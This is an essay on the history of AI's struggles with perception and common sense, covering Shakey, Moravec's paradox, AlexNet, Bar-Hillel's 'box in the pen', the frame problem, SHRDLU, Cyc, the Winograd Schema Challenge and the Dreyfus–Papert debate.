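The Stanford Research Institute group behind the robot Shakey had earlier built neural networks, then abandoned them for symbolic AI. Shakey had wheels, a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors, and a radio link connected it to a large computer. It operated in a few tidy rooms containing large, plain blocks. When someone typed an instruction to move a block, the planning program worked out a route and a series of pushes, and it could replan if something went wrong.

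According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, Shakey could make and carry out such a plan over a period of hours on a very good day. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Muehlhauser quotes, wrote that it "could barely negotiate straight corridors", though Life magazine had imagined it roaming the moon. Both descriptions may be fair, since Shakey's planning was impressive for its time but its vision and movement were not.

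Freddy, a robot at Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, had an arm above a moving table. By 1973 it could pick the wooden parts of a toy car out of a heap, recognise them with an overhead camera and put them together by feel. If it could not recognise a part, it pushed its hand through the heap to spread the pieces. Showing it a new set of parts took an hour or two, and programming a new assembly another day or two. Freddy was more flexible than the factory robots of the time, but a small child can start on a new toy without such preparation.

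In 1979 Moravec's robot, the Stanford Cart, crossed a room full of chairs without help. The 20-metre trip took about five hours, because the computer needed 10 to 15 minutes to analyse the pictures for each metre. It did worse outdoors, partly because shadows moved while it was calculating.

### Moravec's explanation

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec described what is now called Moravec's paradox: computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been improving these skills for hundreds of millions of years, and the brain now performs them so well that people don't notice any effort. Abstract reasoning is a recent ability that people use consciously and badly, so it feels difficult. Early researchers therefore judged problems by how hard they felt,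 and wrongly expected vision to be easier than reasoning.

The most convincing part of the argument is that people are not conscious of how they recognise things. A chess player can tell a programmer the rules and many of the reasons for a move, but nobody can explain how they recognise a cup, so a programmer has to guess how it is done. This lack of awareness does not depend on evolution, though. Practised readers recognise words just as effortlessly, and writing is only about five thousand years old.

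Moravec's paradox also depends on which tasks are compared. Factoring a 300-digit number is very hard for both people and computers, and telling a bright picture from a dark one is easy for both, but such cases go unmentioned because they are not surprising. Moravec was right that checkers and simple logic were easier for computers than perception, but the programs of the 1960s could not do research mathematics by themselves, just as they could not recognise a cup.

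He also thought that computers had been far too slow, and in 1998 he estimated by how much. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. His own vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second.

Matching the human retina would take an estimated billion instructions a second. The computers that controlled the robot Shakey managed less than a million, and even at a full million they would have needed nearly 17 minutes to do one second of the retina's work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the same estimate gives 100 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain.

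The figure for the retina is a sensible rough guide, although it counts only the jobs that Moravec had programmed. Scaling it up by size to the whole brain is much more doubtful, because this assumes that every part of the brain does as much useful computing per gram as the retina, and that programmers would need equally efficient methods for tasks they did not know how to program. A faster computer in 1966 would not have stopped Papert's programs from mistaking printing for edges.

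### Learned features from 2012

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later called AlexNet, in a contest to identify objects in photographs. The contest had 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million labelled pictures for training. AlexNet left the correct answer out of its five best guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which relied on features that people had designed.

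AlexNet overcame two of the perceptron's main problems. It applied the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so what it learned about a shape on the left also applied on the right. It also had eight trained layers. A unit in the first layer responded only to a small patch, but each later layer combined the results of the one before, until the final units drew on the whole picture. Minsky and Papert's limits on local observations therefore did not apply to it. The team trained the network with backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to the error. Researchers in 1961 had lacked such a rule for intermediate units.

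The network's first layer learned to detect edges and patches of colour, without being given a definition of an edge, because detecting them helped to reduce errors. Later layers learned which of these features mattered, so the printing on a cigarette pack could become evidence that the object was a cigarette pack.

The result partly supports Moravec. Training AlexNet took an estimated 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, which would take about 15,000 years at a million operations a second, so nobody could have done it in the 1960s even with the right method. Once trained, though, the network could process ten pictures a second using about 14 billion operations a second. That is only 14 times Moravec's figure for the retina and thousands of times less than his figure for the brain, although naming the main object in a photograph is a small part of human vision.

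By 2015 the best networks made fewer errors on this test than a trained human volunteer had. The categories included tools and cups, which Papert had hoped a machine would recognise soon after August 1966. Current models can describe almost any ordinary photograph. Distant descendants of Rosenblatt's perceptron can also do most of what he imagined in 1958, including recognising people and translating speech.

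## Why the programs lacked common sense

Early programs lacked common-sense knowledge, the everyday facts about objects, people and events that speakers assume and rarely state. One such fact is that a playpen is bigger than a toy box. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation at MIT in the early 1950s, used it in 1960 to argue that computers would not translate as well as people in the foreseeable future.

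### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, told a very short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." John is very happy. If "pen" can mean only a writing tool or a playpen, every reader chooses the playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same. His argument was roughly this:

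1. Some simple sentences contain an ambiguous word but have only one sensible translation in their context.
2. Readers find that translation here because they know the usual sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens, which the text does not mention.
3. A computer could use such knowledge only if somebody gave it a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary.
4. Nobody can do this, because the number of facts that people know is in a sense infinite.
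5. Sentences of this kind occur at least occasionally in the texts that people want to translate.
6. So a computer without a human editor cannot match a qualified translator.

Most of Bar-Hillel's colleagues expected the surrounding words to settle the meaning of an ambiguous word. The mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had launched research on machine translation, thought a computer could find the right meaning by checking enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they also use their own knowledge. Neighbouring words can even mislead. A program that takes "pen" to mean the writing tool whenever "inkstand" is nearby will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly but will mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen", where "pen" means an enclosure.

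Bar-Hillel's claim that people know infinitely many facts was weaker. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. But he agreed that people infer such facts when they need them, so a machine could manage with a finite store of facts and some way of drawing inferences. His more serious point was that nobody had a plan for making a machine draw the right inferences at the right time, which was true in 1960.

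He admitted that he did not know how often such sentences occurred, and supposed that they were rare in some scientific texts. He still warned against thinking that the job was nearly done. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible translations. If a program settles all but four of the words, and those four have three translations each, it reduces the possibilities to 3<sup>4</sup> = 81. Despite this large reduction, he expected the four remaining words to take many times the effort already spent, because they are the hard ones.

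Margaret Masterman, who led a language research group in Cambridge, defended a lower standard. She argued that fully automatic translation could at least be "reasonably idiomatic", and proposed to find out what Bar-Hillel's awkward sentences had in common (Masterman 1959). Bar-Hillel wanted computers and human translators to work together, an idea that Hutchins traces to Bar-Hillel's writing of 1951. Six years after Bar-Hillel's paper, ALPAC also judged unedited machine translation to be out of reach.

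Later systems showed that nobody had to supply the encyclopedia. A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. Few people write that playpens are bigger than toy boxes, but many write about toys in playpens and pens in pockets, and training adjusts the model's weights to fit such patterns. Current models translate Bar-Hillel's "pen" into French as *parc* (playpen) rather than *stylo* (writing pen). A model may have learned this answer from an article about his famous sentence, but the fluent translations of new texts at the WMT conferences are harder to explain that way. Bar-Hillel was right that a translator needs more than a dictionary and the neighbouring words. He was also right that no program would solve the problem in the foreseeable future, since it took about sixty years, but he was wrong to rule out every "imaginable" program.

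### McCarthy's Advice Taker

McCarthy had already proposed a way to give machines common sense, at a conference in Teddington, England, in late 1958. His program, the Advice Taker, would store everything as sentences of logic and deduce what to do from them. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992) quotes his hope that people could improve it "merely by making statements to it", without rewriting the program.

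In McCarthy's example, published in 1959, he is sitting at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The program starts with statements like these:

- at(I, desk), at(desk, home) and at(car, home);
- at(home, county) and at(airport, county);
- walkable(home) and drivable(county);
- if two places are within a walkable area and I am at one of them, I can walk to the other;
- if two places are within a drivable area and I am in my car at one of them, I can drive to the other.

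The desk and the car are both at home, and home is walkable, so he can walk from the desk to the car. The car and the airport are both in the county, which is drivable, so from there he can drive to the airport. Together the two steps achieve the goal, and the program derives the first step, "do(go(desk, car, walking))".

McCarthy used general rules because a list of journeys would be far too long. With 1,000 places in the county, listing every trip from one place to another would take 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 statements.

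Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said in *Discussion of the Paper* that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He objected that a taxi might be cheaper than driving and that the example left out the time of the flight. His main objection was that even a machine with "countless millions of facts" in its memory would need some way to find the few that mattered for a particular problem. He thought this was many orders of magnitude harder than the logic problems Newell and Simon had worked on.

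McCarthy answered that he had not meant the example as a practical travel planner. He thought that even such a small problem contained the conceptual difficulties, and that solving them would make it easy to add more detail. He was much too optimistic about adding detail, but his guess about small problems was a good one, because the next one he studied closely exposed a serious difficulty.

### The frame problem

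In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove by logic that a person who looks up a friend's number and dials it will end up talking to the friend. To complete the proof, they had to add a statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. In formal logic, it does not follow automatically that things stay as they are after an action, so somebody has to state what each action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem.

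The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the problem with two rules. After you paint an object a certain colour, it has that colour. After you move an object to a certain place, it is in that place. Suppose somebody paints a red chair blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that the chair is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because nothing rules out that moving it changed its colour. The program needs two more statements, called frame axioms: moving an object does not change its colour, and painting it does not change its position.

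Two extra statements are no trouble, but the number grows quickly. If there are *M* actions and *N* properties, and each action changes *k* of the properties, the program needs *Mk* statements about what changes and *M*(*N* − *k*) about what does not. For a kitchen robot with 50 actions and 200 properties, where each action changes three properties:

- statements about changes: 50 × 3 = 150;
- frame axioms: 50 × 197 = 9,850.

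With twice as many actions and properties, the robot would need 300 statements about changes and 39,700 frame axioms.

The obvious remedy is one general rule that an action changes only what its description mentions. Ordinary logic can't express this well, because adding a statement never cancels an earlier conclusion. Suppose the rule implies that a moved chair keeps its colour. If someone later adds that a chair moved into a tank of paint changes colour, the program can derive both that such a chair keeps its colour and that it doesn't. Researchers therefore invented logics in which a program can withdraw a conclusion when it gets new information.

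A program that assumes as few changes as possible cannot always rule out implausible events. In an example from 1987, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man. The program should conclude that the man dies, but it can also suppose that the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and that he survives. Each story contains one exception to the rule that things stay the same, so the rule does not favor the sensible one. Researchers had found workable solutions by the late 1990s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

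Programs of the 1970s usually avoided the problem. The planner for the robot Shakey had a list of the facts that each action added or deleted, and it left the others unchanged. This works if the list is complete. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, a spoon in the cup moves too, but a program that updates only the cup's position will still record the spoon as being in the cupboard. A programmer can add spoons to the list, but nobody can foresee every such case, and the important consequences depend on the task. Moving the cup lets the robot fill it if it is making tea, or wipe the shelf if it is cleaning. Bar-Hillel's objection about selecting the relevant facts applies here too, and philosophers still disagree about whether rules could ever meet it.

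McCarthy and Hayes also noticed that they could not list in advance every way the call in the telephone example might fail. The page might be missing from the directory, the line might be out of order, or the friend might suddenly have fallen ill, and they could always think of another possibility.

### Algebra stories and toy blocks

Some programs of the period seemed to understand English because their programmers had chosen subjects that required almost no outside knowledge.

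Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, written at MIT, solved algebra problems from school textbooks. Bobrow (1964), in *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System*, described its input as a "comfortable but restricted subset of English". A textbook chapter, *STUDENT*, gives an example about a man called Tom, who runs 45 advertisements. The number of customers he gets is twice the square of 20 per cent of the number of advertisements. STUDENT treated "the number of customers Tom gets" as an unknown, *x*, and "the number of advertisements he runs" as another, *y*. It turned "is" into an equals sign and "twice" into multiplication by two, which gave

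*x* = 2 × (0.2*y*)<sup>2</sup> and *y* = 45.

So *x* = 2 × 9<sup>2</sup> = 162. The program did not need to know how advertisements relate to customers, or that Tom was a person. It relied on the fact that a school algebra problem always contains equations. It also treated the word "times" as multiplication, so it would have turned "the number of times I went to the movies" into a product of two unknowns.

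Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, finished at MIT around 1970, was far more impressive. Its user typed instructions and questions about coloured blocks, pyramids and a box on a simulated table, and a simulated arm moved the objects on a screen. In one exchange, the user told it to pick up a big red block. According to Sarah Lawrence College's *SHRDLU the Robot*, a green cube was on top, so the arm put the cube on the table first. The user then told the program to find a block "taller than the one you are holding" and put it into the box.

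SHRDLU interpreted "the one you are holding" by looking up what was in the arm, the red block. It then compared the heights of the other blocks with that one and found a taller blue block. The word "it" could grammatically have meant either block. SHRDLU chose the blue one, printed a message explaining this assumption, put down the red block and moved the blue one into the box.

SHRDLU could do this because the table was a micro-world, with a complete list of the objects and their shapes, sizes, colours and positions. For the program, anything not on the list did not exist. When the arm moved a block, SHRDLU updated the list and could safely leave the rest unchanged. A few of its answers show how shallow its knowledge was. Asked whether a pyramid could support another pyramid, it replied that it did not know, because there was no example on the table. When the user told it to stack two pyramids,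 it tried and failed. The part of the program that moved the blocks had the relevant information, but the part that answered questions could not use it.

SHRDLU could also accept new facts. When a user said he owned the blocks that were not red but nothing that supported a pyramid, the program correctly worked out that he did not own the box. But "own" was only a label on certain objects. Nothing in the program connected it with buying, lending or stealing, and to add those, a programmer would have had to define money, promises and the police as well.

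Winograd was careful about his claims. Dreyfus quotes him as saying that earlier programs such as STUDENT owed their success to a "severe and careful restriction" of what they tried to understand, and that SHRDLU understood language "in a limited domain". Other people committed the first-step fallacy by seeing SHRDLU as a step towards conversation about anything.

### Why micro-worlds did not join up

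Minsky and Papert, the leaders of the MIT laboratory, knew that micro-worlds were unrealistic. In a 1970 passage that Dreyfus quotes, they called a micro-world a "fairyland" and wrote that almost every statement about it would be false of the real world. Their *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970) also acknowledged to their sponsor that programs were very good at puzzles and games but could "hardly approach the competence of a small child" on matters such as space, time and people's desires.

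Minsky and Papert hoped to build many small theories, each covering one part of life, and then combine them. They conjectured that each theory would be fairly compact. One of their examples was the fable in which a fox flatters a crow into singing so that the crow drops its meat. Simpler grammar does not help a program answer whether the fox really thinks the crow has a lovely voice. The program needs information about flattery, which makes sense only to someone who already understands that people say things for purposes other than telling the truth.

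Eugene Charniak, a student of Minsky's, ran into trouble with even simpler stories in his 1972 thesis. In one, two girls are shopping for Jack's birthday present, and one decides to buy a kite. The other tells her not to, because Jack already has a kite and "will make you take it back". "It" means the new kite, although the last kite mentioned is the one Jack has. SHRDLU could work out what "it" meant by checking a list of blocks, but a reader of this story needs knowledge that extends beyond kites: people give presents on birthdays, one kite is usually enough, and shops take back things they have sold.

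The micro-world method failed because it saved work by having the programmer decide in advance which facts could matter, while ordinary stories also depend on facts the programmer left out. Enlarging SHRDLU's table would have made room for more blocks, but the program would still have contained no information about birthdays.

### Counting the facts

In the introduction to a book he edited in 1968, Minsky estimated how much a machine would have to know. His impression was that a person has fewer than ten areas of knowledge with more than 10,000 facts in each. From this he concluded that a machine would need about 100,000 "elements of knowledge" to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, if properly organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence. He told readers who did not believe him to "multiply the figures by ten".

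In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started to write the facts down. His project, Cyc, employed people to enter common-sense statements in a logical language. Lenat (1995) gave some examples:

- You have to be awake to eat.
- You can't remember events that have not happened yet.
- Half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

Common-sense facts rarely appear in books, even children's books, because stating them would confuse or insult the reader. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of them, it could read ordinary text and learn the rest by itself.

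| | Amount of knowledge |
|---|---|
| Minsky, 1968 | 100,000 elements for ordinary situations, 1 million for great intelligence; ten times as many for doubters |
| Lenat, 1986 | at least 250,000 rules, taking 1,000 person-years |
| Minsky, 2006 | a few dozen million items |
| Cyc after forty years | about 30 million assertions, taking 2,000 person-years |

The last row comes from Yuxi Liu's history of the project, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025). The work cost $200 million, or nearly $7 an assertion, and the breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. Cyc's final count of assertions was 300 times Minsky's figure for ordinary good sense and three times his highest figure, but Cyc still could not learn by reading as a child can.

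Minsky's later estimate, in "Commonsense Knowledge and Reasoning", a section of his book *The Emotion Machine*, assumed about a million facts in each of a few dozen areas of life. This is close to what Cyc contained, but the match does little to confirm the estimate, since Cyc did not have common sense. The comparison is also rough, because Minsky never defined an "element" and always said that the organisation of the knowledge mattered as much as the amount. Even so, his 1968 estimate suggested that the task would take only a few years of typing. He was more cautious by 1982, when he told a reporter that the AI problem was "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken".

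Marvin Minsky offered an explanation for the early optimism in "Uncommon Sense", a section of *The Society of Mind*. He pointed out that a 1956 program for logic and a 1961 program for calculus could handle college-level problems with no more than about a hundred facts each, most of them similar to one another. Researchers could easily suppose that a child's knowledge would require even fewer facts.

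Cyc did have some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc contained the rule that people who sit together know each other. But the company behind Cyc still had to interview experts for each new customer and enter what they said.

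In 1974, McCarthy wrote that most AI researchers wanted better ways of representing knowledge before they tried to make machines acquire it automatically. The Cyc project followed that order. Language models succeeded by starting with automatic acquisition, because training produces the representation along with the knowledge.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

One of Winograd's sentences also became the model for a test. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" is replaced with "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. In 2011 Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed a collection of such pairs as an alternative to Turing's imitation game, and he developed the test with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. Another pair uses the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because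 it's too big", where "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. As in Bar-Hillel's sentence, the meaning depends on the sizes of the objects.

The pairs were supposed to stop programs from succeeding by using shortcuts. The two versions in each pair are almost identical but have different answers, so a program that always picks the more common noun gets exactly one right and scores 50 per cent. People usually score over 90 per cent. In a 2016 contest, the best program scored 58 per cent.

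A language model can take the test by calculating how likely the sentence is with "the trophy" in place of "it", and then with "the suitcase". The more likely version is its answer. Scores rose quickly on the standard set of 273 questions. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached about 71 per cent in 2019, and another model reached 90 per cent that year after training on thousands of similar problems. GPT-3 scored about 88 per cent in 2020 without that training.

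Davis and Morgenstern accepted in 2022 that language models had beaten the challenge, but not that the models had common sense. Their doubt was reasonable, because the questions had been on the internet for years and some were probably in the training text. Some pairs also contained a clue that let a program answer without reasoning. If a racing car overtakes a school bus because "it" was going fast, a program can work out what "it" refers to just by associating racing cars with speed.

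Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle tested this in 2019 with WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 new problems. They had filtered out many problems that could be solved by word associations. The best model at first scored 79 per cent, while people scored 94 per cent. Word associations had therefore probably helped with the original questions, but they could not explain the whole result, since 79 per cent is far above chance. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent on WinoGrande.

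The dispute is partly about what the test was meant to measure. It was too narrow to measure general common sense, because choosing between two nouns is a small part of what a child can do. But Bar-Hillel's claim was about a specific task. He said that no program could use knowledge of the world to find the meaning of an ambiguous word. Language models do this, whether or not they reason as people do.

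### Everyday reasoning in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that representing and reasoning about common sense "still must be done", and that current systems lacked it despite their apparent success. Models have since improved a great deal. SimpleBench tests them with multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, full of irrelevant details meant to mislead a model. The best model scored about 42 per cent in the autumn of 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 76 per cent in late 2025. A small group of people scored about 84 per cent.

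AI models were still making strange mistakes in early 2026. People shared a question about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Several well-known models recommended walking because the distance was so short. McCarthy's 1958 airport example had included the car's position as a premise. The models' training data surely included the fact that a car wash needs a car, but the models did not use it. This is close to Bar-Hillel's complaint about selecting the relevant facts.

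## Hubert Dreyfus's criticism and the replies to it

Hubert Dreyfus took Bar-Hillel's complaint about selecting the relevant facts and applied it to the whole of AI. He taught philosophy at MIT, and his brother Stuart was a computer specialist at RAND. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Dreyfus through Stuart to evaluate its AI work, which Newell and Simon led. He developed a talk he gave there in August 1964 into a paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). It compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. Dreyfus thought the existing methods were close to their limit.

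### Early success, then difficulty

Dreyfus looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. Pattern recognition had been hard from the start. In the other three he found the same history, an impressive early result followed by unexpected trouble:

- In chess, a program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a six-by-six board in 1956. Nine years later, he wrote, the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played badly on a full board. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves.
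- In mathematics, Herbert Gelernter, who wrote IBM's geometry prover, had said in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. They were not.
- In translation, five government agencies had spent about $16 million, and the main result was a better idea of how complicated language is.

Most of the facts Dreyfus cited were right, but his selection was narrow. Seymour Papert of MIT later pointed out that most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology of early papers. Reading only a field's early papers makes progress appear to stop after the first successes.

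### Three human abilities

Dreyfus thought the programs had stalled because people solve problems in ways that the programs did not even attempt. He described three abilities.

Dreyfus argued that people rely on fringe consciousness, a vague awareness of things outside the centre of attention. Someone may notice a ticking clock only when it stops, for example. His main evidence was a transcript that Newell and Simon had published of a chess player thinking aloud, which begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook". The player then works through possible moves one at a time, as a program would. Dreyfus asked how the player had noticed the rook. People consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move, so the player could hardly have checked every piece and all its defenders. Simon answered that the player had searched unconsciously, using heuristics. Dreyfus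 replied that if unconscious search worked so well, it was odd that the player stopped using it after finding the rook and did the rest slowly and consciously.

Another ability was telling the essential from the inessential. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a planning program for logic problems that used twelve operations. They classed eight as essential because these made large changes to an expression, and four as inessential because they did little more than reorder its symbols. The program ignored the inessential details, solved the simpler problem that remained, and used the solution as a plan for the full one. This worked, but Dreyfus observed that the programmers had sorted the operations beforehand, which in his view was the part that required insight.

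The third was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" may mean a few inches away when said to a child in a crowd and a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. The listener makes the phrase only as precise as the situation requires. Dreyfus thought that a computer would need exact rules to do the same, and that nobody could write them because the goals behind a remark are often vague too.

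From this he drew up a classification of intelligent activities and a forecast for each:

| Kind of activity | Examples | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by repetition | memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | good |
| Everyday and informal | riddles, translating ordinary language, recognising distorted patterns | none |
| Simple and formal | noughts and crosses, checkers, elementary logic | good |
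| Complex and formal | chess, Go, mathematics with no mechanical method of proof | slight |

Seven years later Dreyfus expanded the paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*. He attributed the field's optimism to four assumptions: that the brain works like a set of on-off switches, that the mind follows formal rules, that all knowledge can be expressed as such rules, and that the world consists of separate facts. He also argued that people know what matters in a situation because they have bodies and needs. A reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* agreed that small early successes had led to overconfidence, and noted that Dreyfus had collected many examples.

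### The first-step fallacy

Two of the field's leaders, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus wrote that by that standard, climbing a tree for the first time would count as "tangible progress toward flight to the moon", since it brings the climber slightly nearer the moon even though he can't get there by climbing.

Assuming that an early success lies on a continuous path to the final goal is now called the first-step fallacy. Dreyfus later credited the name to Bar-Hillel, who had warned translation researchers against the same error in 1960.

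Some first steps do lead to the goal, however. Dostert had compared his 1954 translation demonstration to the Wright brothers' flights at Kitty Hawk. The first of those flights lasted twelve seconds, and less than sixteen years later two airmen flew nonstop across the Atlantic. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, launched in 1926, is an even better test of Dreyfus's comparison. It rose only 41 feet, lower than many trees, but it was progress towards the moon because a larger rocket of the same kind could keep going.

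So the size of the first success is a poor guide to later progress. A better guide is whether the method will still work on the harder parts of the problem. An aircraft still needed wings, an engine and movable control surfaces to cross an ocean. The Georgetown program depended on codes that Garvin had fitted to a few dozen sentences, and every new sentence could require more of them. Researchers could have found this out in an afternoon, instead of ten years, by testing the program on a few Russian sentences that Garvin had not seen.

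Dreyfus risked assuming that a method had failed because it had stopped improving. Chess programs had made little progress by 1965, but a program using tree search eventually beat the world champion. Rosenblatt's perceptron looked even less promising, yet today's neural networks descend from it.

### Papert's reply

Newell and Simon criticised the RAND paper vigorously, but Papert wrote the longest reply. In a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968), he said that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong" and that Dreyfus dismissed as impossible some programs that a beginner could write.

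Some of Dreyfus's errors were plain. He had put checkers among the simple games partly because a program could "explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert gave seven as a plausible average number of legal moves. At that average, looking twenty moves ahead means searching 7<sup>20</sup>, or about 80 quadrillion, lines of play, which would take some 2,500 years at a million a second. Checkers programs, like chess programs, could not search everything, so the two games differed only in degree.

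Papert named two of the fallacies. One, the "superhuman human" fallacy, is holding machines to a standard that people don't meet. Dreyfus had argued that a program betting on horses would have to ignore some facts that might matter, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner, so it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert answered that any human gambler also overlooks things and sometimes does worse than another gambler.

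The "unthinkable" fallacy is to conclude that no procedure exists because one can't think of it. Dreyfus had written that a computer could not interpret words in context, because the meaning of each word depends on the others and the program would go round in a circle. Papert compared this to the equations *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, but anyone who has learned algebra can work out that *x* is 100 and *y* is 1. This was a good answer, and four years later Waltz's program for interpreting drawings settled thousands of possible labels that depended on each other in the same way.

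Papert also objected that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if every program so far had failed, he argued, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed. He thought a truly intelligent system would have to be large because it would need a great deal of knowledge, so small experiments by one or two programmers were weak evidence about the limits of computers. His prediction about size was one of the best in the dispute, although he expected people to program much of the knowledge.

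The reply was much weaker as a defence of the field's prospects. Papert insisted that there was "no stagnation" only eighteen months after he had planned to have a computer naming household objects by the end of a summer. He also said that he was debating only Dreyfus's arguments, not his conclusions. Refuting an argument that something is impossible doesn't show that it is likely to happen soon. Papert's examples of programs that coped with ambiguity came from algebra stories, geometric puzzles and drawings of blocks, in all of which the programmer had limited in advance what could matter.

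### The game against Mac Hack

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Richard Greenblatt's chess program Mac Hack, then about as strong as a good high-school player. Dreyfus lost. The newsletter of a society for AI researchers printed the game, and its only comment was Dreyfus's remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction.

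Dreyfus was right about that sentence. He had also written that for a game like chess, with fixed rules and a finite number of positions, the objection to machines was "only a practical" one. He never said that a computer could not beat him or any other amateur, so the game did not refute any specific forecast he had made.

But Dreyfus did make predictions about chess. He wrote that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot", because a heuristic that skips most moves will sometimes skip the winning one. He also expected programs to reach a fundamental limit if they tried to judge positions more finely, because deciding whether a piece is in danger may require considering whether checkmate is possible, which may in turn require knowing which pieces are in danger.

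Papert replied that programmers write definitions that refer to themselves all the time. The factorial of a number *n*, for example, is *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1, and the calculation ends because the factorial of 0 is 1. Chess programs already worked similarly, valuing a position by the positions that could follow it and stopping at a chosen depth. Deep Blue did the same thirty years later and beat the world champion, so Dreyfus was wrong to forecast that significant progress in chess would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

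Dreyfus remarked in a footnote that wherever anyone had compared the two, programs without heuristics had done at least as well as programs with them. He stressed the example of Hao Wang's logic program, which easily outperformed the Logic Theorist. Chess programmers reached a similar conclusion in 1973, when they found that examining every move worked better than selecting a few. Dreyfus took his observation as a sign that heuristic programming was failing. He accepted that only experiments could show how much progress faster machines and better programs would bring, but he thought the limit might be near.

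### Symbolic programs or all digital computers

Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's opponents. After reading Dreyfus's 1965 paper, he decided that its criticisms of the methods of the time were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", and that AI researchers had hardly answered them. He admits that he can't know what he would have thought of the paper without fifty years of hindsight. Still, the later history of those methods supports his judgment. GPS never became able to formulate its own problems, SHRDLU worked only in a simulated world of blocks on a table, and Cyc did not acquire common sense.

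Dreyfus's claims about digital computers are harder to defend. Muehlhauser thinks that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a digital computer, he meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the 1960s. This reading fits much of the paper, but Dreyfus also looked forward to "non-digital automata" and wrote that machines able to handle everyday tasks "could not be digital computers".

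Dreyfus knew of the objection that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so a digital computer could in principle simulate it and produce the same behaviour. He accepted this but thought it useless in practice, because nobody knew the equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. He did not consider simulating something much simpler than a brain, such as a network of artificial neurons that learns from examples. Rosenblatt had already done this on an IBM 704 in 1958.

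Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus later took neural networks seriously. They described two rival traditions in AI, one based on logic and problem solving, the other on statistics and learning. They were more sympathetic to the second because a network can learn to recognise something without anyone listing its features. But they doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and had something like a human body.

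The systems of 2026 are neural networks running on digital computers. They translate ordinary language, answer riddles and recognise distorted pictures, all of which Dreyfus had put in the class with no prospects. Computers also play chess and Go better than any person and have proved important theorems, which he had put in the class with slight prospects. His classification therefore failed as a forecast. The language models learned mostly from text, without bodies or needs, which also counts against his later view.

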